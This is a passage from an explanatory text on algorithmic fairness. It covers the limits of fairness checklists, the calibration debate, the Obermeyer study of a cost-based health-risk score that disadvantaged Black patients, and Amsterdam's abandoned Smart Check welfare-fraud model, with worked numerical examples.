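Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify fairness, in a sense they define precisely.

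Suppose a score takes four values, and a tester checks that two groups have the same average score and the same share of people scoring above 50.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 80 | 25 | 35 |

Both groups have an average score of 50, and half of each group scores above 50, so the score passes. But if an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, that includes 25% of group A and 35% of group B. The tester can add a check at 70, but if the score can take enough other values, someone can construct two new groups that pass every check and whose scores still differ.

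The general proof, which covers two groups and a binary outcome, uses geometry. A criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of people's data, such as whether the model accepts them. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's whole data distribution as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Let $\delta$ be the vector from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion is a direction $v$ in the same space, and the gap it detects is the inner product $\langle v, \delta \rangle$, which is zero when $v$ and $\delta$ are perpendicular. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so $\delta$ can be perpendicular to all of them without being zero. A further criterion that points along $\delta$ then detects the difference that the listed criteria miss.

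"Residual unfairness" in the theorem is the length of $\delta$ when the model has passed every test on the list, which equals the largest gap that any criterion of a standard size could still detect. It measures how far apart the groups' data are, not whether the model harms anyone. If men and women work different hours, residual unfairness can be positive even for a model that ignores hours. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem therefore rules out a very demanding certificate, a guarantee that no comparison of averages could ever detect a difference between the groups.

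The theorem also has exceptions. If the data can take only $d$ different values, $d-1$ well-chosen criteria are enough to show that the groups are identical. A finite list can also certify a limited family of criteria, such as every weighted sum of the input variables. The theorem does not cover individual or causal definitions of fairness. A short list may also capture most of the difference between groups. In a standard income dataset, the best 12 criteria captured all but 10% of the squared distance between men and women. In the Broward data, the best two did the same for Black and white defendants.

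The older conflicts come back when the list becomes infinite. Equal selection rates at every possible cut-off give the score the same distribution in both groups. Equal error rates at every cut-off do the same among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ be the arrows between the groups for these two sets of people, and let $\omega$ be the arrow in group $b$ from people without the outcome to people with it. Then

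$$\delta = \delta_0 + p_a\,(\delta_1 - \delta_0) + (p_a - p_b)\,\omega$$

If a score passes both infinite lists, $\delta$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ are all zero. Since the base rates differ, $\omega$ must also be zero, so the score carries no information about the outcome. This repeats the first proof with whole distributions in place of rates. Matsui Smola and Smola derive the other two conflicts by comparing average scores with base rates.

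The same equation limits yes-or-no decisions in a way that a tester can use:

$$|TPR - FPR| \leq \frac{\text{selection gap} + \text{larger error-rate gap}}{|p_a - p_b|}$$

Two of the rules in the loan example exactly meet this limit. Both have a 50-point difference between $TPR$ and $FPR$, and the base-rate gap is 20 points, so the gaps on the right must total at least 10 points. All 10 points are in selection rates under the equalized odds rule and in error rates under the demographic parity rule. Unless the lender accepts a less accurate rule, it can only choose between the two kinds of gap or mix them.

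### Limits on a single measure

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) asks whether a system can be accurate and also equal across groups on just one measure, such as the share of wrong decisions. Suppose a fifth of patients have a condition that even the best possible rule misdiagnoses 30% of the time, and the same rule is wrong for 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 10%. No rule can bring the first group's error rate below 30%, so equalizing the rates would mean raising everyone else's to 30%.

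Than traces such floors to different causes. Some tasks are harder for one group, as in this example, and only more informative data could help. In other cases the model type is too simple to capture the group's patterns, and a richer model could fix this.

Than proves a further theorem about learning from limited data. It covers tasks where a perfect rule exists and uses the ratio of the error rate outside a chosen group to the error rate inside it. For any learning method, there is a task on which the average ratio is at least 1/4. This bound is consistent with perfect equality, which gives a ratio of 1, so it does not prove Than's claim that limited data make inequality unavoidable. Models do often perform worse for groups with little data, but the theorem is not evidence of this.

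Better data or models can lower the floors that Than describes, and better prediction also eases the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The checklist theorem leaves less room for improvement, because adding items to a finite checklist never produces the full certificate.

### Which criterion to give up

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, so a fair system can violate them. In his example, each person is in one of two rooms and holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The predictor uses all the available information and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

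Suppose each room holds 20 people and the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which Hedden concluded is the one criterion that might be necessary for fairness.

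*People are not coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the coin example does not apply to most automated decisions. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a credit score describes how other people with similar records behaved, and the lender applies it to someone who may be different. The paper accepts that some kind of fair system can violate the criteria, but argues that equal error rates might still be necessary for the systems in common use. This distinction weakens Hedden's argument, but the paper would still need to show why judging people by the records of others makes equal error rates a requirement.

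The main argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 60% meant a 70% chance of repayment for women and a 50% chance for men, a lender who knew this would have a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. But calibration is not sufficient for fairness. If 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would repay, a lender could give everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 40%, then accept only people above 50%. The scores would be calibrated, but the lender would refuse every applicant in group B.

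Critics also object that everyone belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for women and for Black applicants but not for Black women, so a Black woman's score can imply different probabilities depending on which group she is counted in. Extending calibration to every group she belongs to, down to a group of one, would require perfect prediction. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness. He argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

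The law professor Deborah Hellman defended comparing error rates in 2020. She argued that predictive parity and calibration concern what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. She therefore compared the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's Broward data, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. If jailing a harmless person is equally bad whatever their race, and releasing a dangerous person is too, the difference between these ratios needs an explanation.

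The coin example is also a problem for this argument. Room A has three false positives for every false negative and room B has one, although the predictor uses the same cut-off in both. The ratio depends on how risk is spread within each group, as do the false positive rates that Corbett-Davies and colleagues criticised. Hellman's claim is still consistent with the example, because she held only that an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, not that it makes a system unfair in itself. Hedden likewise allows that violating a criterion can be some evidence of unfairness. The two differ mainly over how much suspicion unequal errors should raise, which depends on facts that the rates leave out, such as whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict.

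## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

In Broward, nobody could measure how far arrests differed from crimes, because crimes that led to no arrest left no record. Hospitals, by contrast, record diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs, so researchers can check the outcome a model predicts against the one that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial score that predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and found that Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

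### Choosing patients for extra care

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems have to choose whom to enrol. Ideally they would pick the patients who would benefit most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Instead, they usually assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and they buy software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

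The score uses one year of insurance claims to predict costs in the next. Its inputs include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. The developers deliberately left out race. At the large teaching hospital that supplied the data, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for enrolment. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

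Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They compared people with the same score by counting each person's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies, the gap in the standard blood-sugar measure for diabetes implied a 30% difference in mortality.

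To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a score without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions in the coming year, which a model could only predict.

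### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The score was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score had similar average costs that year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

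Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, although they had more emergency care and dialysis. Even insured patients may struggle to get care because they lack transport or childcare, or have a job that is hard to leave for an appointment. Distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may also contribute to the gap. In one trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

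A simplified model shows how these facts fit together. Let $H$ be a patient's number of conditions, $C$ their cost and $R$ the score, and suppose the health system spends $k_g$ dollars per condition on people in group $g$, so that $C = k_g H$. If the score is calibrated for cost, patients with a score of $r$ cost $r$ dollars on average in both groups. Their average number of conditions is therefore

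$$E[H \mid R=r, G=g] = \frac{r}{k_g}$$

At every score, the group that the system spends less on per condition is sicker. More accurate cost predictions do not help, because the gap comes from $k_g$, not from prediction errors.

Suppose $k_g$ is $2,000 for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and a model predicts everyone's cost exactly. A hospital enrols each patient whose predicted cost is above $7,000.

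| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | 40 people at $4,000 | 20 people at $3,000 |
| Three conditions | 30 people at $6,000 | 20 people at $4,500 |
| Four conditions | 20 people at $8,000 | 30 people at $6,000 |
| Five conditions | 10 people at $10,000 | 30 people at $7,500 |
| Enrolled | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Enrolled, among people with four or more conditions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 60 |

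When the label is a cost above $7,000, this model satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all at once. The impossibility proofs don't apply, because the base rate of high costs is 30% in both groups and the predictions are perfect. Yet the hospital turns away half of the Black patients with four or more conditions and none of the white patients with that many.

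### Trying other labels

Cost was a conventional choice. Insurers already record it accurately, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Some developers want to predict cost for its own sake, as *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out, while others use it as a stand-in for future health needs.

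Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data without using race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, using data held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
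|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubled the Black share of the top group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but captured about as much of the avoidable cost. This weakens the business case for predicting total cost, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in savings would do better to predict avoidable costs, which would also raise the Black share to 21%.

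Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rate as the doctors did, would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a trial, and the company had not yet put the new label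 into its product. The remedy is attractive legally as well as medically because it treats patients with the same data identically and needs no separate thresholds by race.

### The limits of the record

The hospital could have run every common outcome-based test on its cost data without finding the problem. As with the two lending situations that Hardt and colleagues constructed, a test that uses only race, scores and costs cannot distinguish this hospital from one where patients of any race with the same score are equally sick. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can satisfy calibration or equalized odds and still preserve a bias in the outcome.

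Demographic parity does not use the label, but here it would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who automatically qualified, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times the rate for white patients. The four-fifths rule would have flagged adverse impact on white patients, with a ratio of 0.63. Black patients' rate was higher because they were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, but it was still too low for how sick they were.

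Health records have faults too. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. Black patients in the study were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. They may therefore have had more undiagnosed conditions, in which case the study understated the gap. Measurements can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and vary in accuracy across racial groups. A count of conditions also treats mild and severe illness alike, and it does not measure how much the programme would help each patient.

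Enrolment in the programme can also change a patient's costs, which the model uses as its label. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released and found that the error in using cost to measure illness differed between enrolled and unenrolled patients. One likely reason is that enrolled patients are supervised more closely, so they receive more treatment and cost more. A model retrained on later costs may therefore learn partly from which patients the old model selected.

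Removing suspicious inputs does not reliably fix the bias. In a later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-authors advise developers to concentrate on the target, because a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". The choice of inputs can still affect how large the bias is. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), the researchers trained a simple and a complex model to predict cost from the released data, and the simple model found more high-need patients at every programme size. Extra inputs that reveal who has access to care can make a cost prediction more accurate but a worse guide to illness. A hospital with only a biased label may therefore do better with fewer inputs, but a better label solves more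 of the problem.

### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care-management models on a nationally representative US survey and found that they inherited the same bias, so the fault is not confined to one company's product. Health-care use can also distort predictions of disease. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are irrelevant to strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care. The checklist includes a question for developers about whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

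According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there was no agreed quantitative method for checking whether deployed models produce biased results. Readmission is itself a questionable label, because a patient who needs to return but struggles to get to a hospital may never be counted.

AEquity, a more recent proposal, is a method for choosing between labels before a developer builds the full model. It measures how readily a model learns each label for each group. Its developers tested it on the health-cost case in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels. They report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. An early check would therefore need little data, but the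 method can find a good label only if someone includes one among the candidates. The test also used a case whose answer was already known, so it is not evidence about the models hospitals use now.

### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI models that support clinical decisions. HHS includes risk-assessment and eligibility tools, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

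eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) prohibits hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations from discriminating through these tools. Since 1 May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

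The duty to look for risky tools therefore depends on a tool's inputs, not its label. It would cover the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied only because the inputs included age and sex. If the developers had removed both, a hospital would have had no specific duty to identify the score, even though the bias against Black patients came from the label. The general ban would still apply. The rule also does not require anyone to calculate a fairness measure or compare the label with another record of health.

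Enforcement looked uncertain even before the deadline. The American College of Radiology cited changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of several online compliance resources. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. The section on decision tools remained in force, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, age, disability and other aspects of sex.

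A larger change followed in July 2026, when HHS ended disparate impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI, which leaves the wording of the section 1557 rule unchanged. But section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and its enforcement procedures, so it is unclear whether HHS would act against a score like this one, whose developers left out race and aimed only to predict costs.

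## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

A hospital was already using the health-care score when outside researchers found its bias. Amsterdam tried to catch bias before it affected anyone. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. City staff tested the model for bias, corrected it and tested it again, then ran it on live applications in 2023. The model was again biased, but in a different way, and the city stopped the pilot that November.

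*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that independent evidence about such systems is scarce. Smart Check is an exception because the city gave its code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The results therefore depend on the city's honesty, although they largely matched its internal reports. Lighthouse's joint story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

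### What the city built

Amsterdam's officials had in mind a national scandal in which an algorithm helped the Dutch government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find a higher share of real errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*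 (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcodes. But *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) also gives income as an example of a proxy, and Smart Check used income information. The city could not remove every proxy, because a welfare office can hardly ignore income.

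City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If investigators had been harsher on some groups, the model could learn to copy that bias. The cases were also unusual, since more than 50% were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

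The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. After the first meeting in autumn 2021, its objections led the city to drop age and reduce the number of inputs. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* it cites the council's "valuable input" as an example of good participation but omits the council's request to stop the experiment.

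### Choosing what to equalize

Here a false positive is a person whom the model flagged without good reason. Lighthouse calculated four measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
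| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, one minus the positive predictive value, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS because of the same kind of conflict between measures.

The city chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the last measure was about the efficiency of the predictions, not their effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also practical because a tester needs only the size of each group and investigators' findings on the people the model flagged. The false positive rate in the third row also requires the truth about the people the model didn't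 flag.

The weakness of this choice is that the false positive share mixes the model's errors with the base rate. If $p$ is the share of a group that deserves investigation and $FPR$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{false positive share} = FPR \times (1-p)$$

The figures in the table imply that $p$ was 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 15%, the model would still have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones. An honest applicant might reasonably care more about that difference than about each group's false positive share.

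In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

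The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

### Reweighting the training cases

To fix the nationality gap, the city used reweighting, a technique that Kamiran and Calders described in 2012. During training, a model tries to minimise its total error over all past cases. Reweighting makes some cases count for more in that total and others for less, until group and outcome are statistically unrelated. The standard weight for a case from group $g$ with outcome $y$ is

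$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}$$

This is the number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose a city has 800 past investigations, half of which found a problem.

| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
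| Non-Western, no problem | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |

Before weighting, investigators found problems in 40% of Western cases and 67% of non-Western cases. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so inputs that are only proxies for nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as these. The city needed nationality data only for training, and the finished model gave the same score to any two applicants with the same inputs.

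Reweighting treats the whole difference between groups as something to remove, whether it came from investigators' prejudice or from people in one group making more errors. It also doesn't target the false positive share directly, so the designer has to retrain the model to see how that share changes.

On past data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed too. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct any other gap, and men did no better than before. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for.

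The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. Lighthouse calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The proofs rule out exact equality on every measure when base rates differ, but a correction can still reduce several gaps at once, as Hsu and colleagues showed with their method.

### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August. Unlike in the earlier tests, a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer checked each flag before a colleague began a full investigation, and a third employee made the final decision.

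The direction of the bias reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also failed in its main purpose, because it sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Accounts differ on how directly the city could compare the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications, but according to Lighthouse the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a side-by-side test of bias.

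Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot, and later explained that he could not have justified an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still contains the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

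### Why the gap came back

Nobody has established the cause, but chance may be part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. Then $z$ is 1.4, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the same 22% gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Lighthouse also compared applicants in eight ways, by sex, nationality, parenthood and several age limits. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, a tester would get at least one false alarm about a third of the time. The same uncertainty applies to the encouraging results before the pilot, since a gap can also disappear by chance in a small test.

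A better-documented problem is that the training cases did not resemble ordinary applicants. The model with equal false positive shares of 15% wrongly flagged 37% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 28% of honest Dutch ones. If it kept those error rates in a population where only 7% of each group deserved investigation, the false positive shares would rise to 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. The same model would wrongly flag about twice as many people, and the shares would differ by nine points.

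This explains how Smart Check could flag too many people. Lighthouse likewise concluded that the threshold was too low for the pilot, and thought that raising it would have been an easy fix. But the example doesn't explain the direction of the new gap, because it puts non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, while the pilot disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The weights may have overcorrected. They offset a difference between groups in past investigations, and the correction would have been too large if that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold might not have solved this, and it could have widened or narrowed the gaps between groups.

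The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those of 2021, and investigators may have applied the vague label differently in live cases. Poor record-keeping makes these explanations hard to separate. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

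The choice of test data alone can change a fairness result. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes another of the city's models, used to detect illegal holiday rentals. When analysts mixed old and new cases in the test data, their measure of the gap in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16. They checked that the model performed equally well either way. A mixed test cannot show how well a model handles change over time, because the training data includes cases from the same period as the test data. Testing on the newest cases is closer to how the model is used after launch.

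### Corrections in eight other settings

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) examined how reliably a different correction works, one that sets a separate threshold for each group without changing the trained model. Narla applied it to 21 combinations of model and dataset in eight evaluations, which covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and farm lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two evaluations used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources.

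Equalizing selection rates on the training data mostly helped when the original gap was large. It narrowed the gap on new records in 9 of the 14 cases where rates had differed by more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5. In farm lending, for example, one model's gap grew from 0.9 points to 3.1. Smart Check originally flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at rates about 18 points apart. Narla had only three cases between 5 and 20 points, all from one dataset with gaps of 7 to 9 points.

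Most of the failures in the high-gap cases came from how Narla measured the gap. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and groups this small determined the largest gap. After Narla set aside groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure occurred with a random forest that had memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on those data did not work well for new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on records not used in training, the model's gap fell from 24 points to less than 1.

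Even a successful correction could have an unwelcome side effect. One consumer-loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, which would pass a fairness test based only on that ratio. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in how the software traded off the two kinds of error, and Narla did not separate the effect of this change from that of the fairness constraint.

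Narla recommends continuous monitoring after launch and tested a method that adds up small excesses over an allowed gap until the total triggers an alert. The method detected five models whose corrected gaps grew back, but Narla had simulated the change and chosen its size, so the study can't show how often corrections fail in use. Smart Check is a real case of a gap that came back, although the correction used a different technique.

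### Two readings of the failure

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, considers Smart Check proof that fairness cannot be engineered. Before the pilot, he warned officials that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse did not compare groups by sex and nationality together, so the pilot cannot confirm this warning, but the gap for parents is a similar problem. De Zwart also objects to judging people by what others did in the past, which no correction would change. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

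Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, not adding some optimization afterwards. The city's handbook similarly calls structural bias a social issue first and a technical one second. Better procedures also may not win over the people affected. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

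On a more favourable reading, the tests served their purpose. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam tested for bias, checked its correction in a limited pilot and dropped the project when the results were bad. This is a strong argument for live pilots, since Smart Check had passed the earlier tests. But the pilot also caused harm, because the people it wrongly flagged faced real investigations.

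The case is weaker evidence against technical correction in general. The city tried one correction, for one trait, with training data that suited the task poorly, and did not try again. Bias was also not the only reason to stop. The model flagged more people for investigation and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them, so there would have been little reason to use it even if every gap had been zero.

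Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often, as Smart Check did in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always argued this. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

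## Meta's settlement on who sees housing, job and credit adverts

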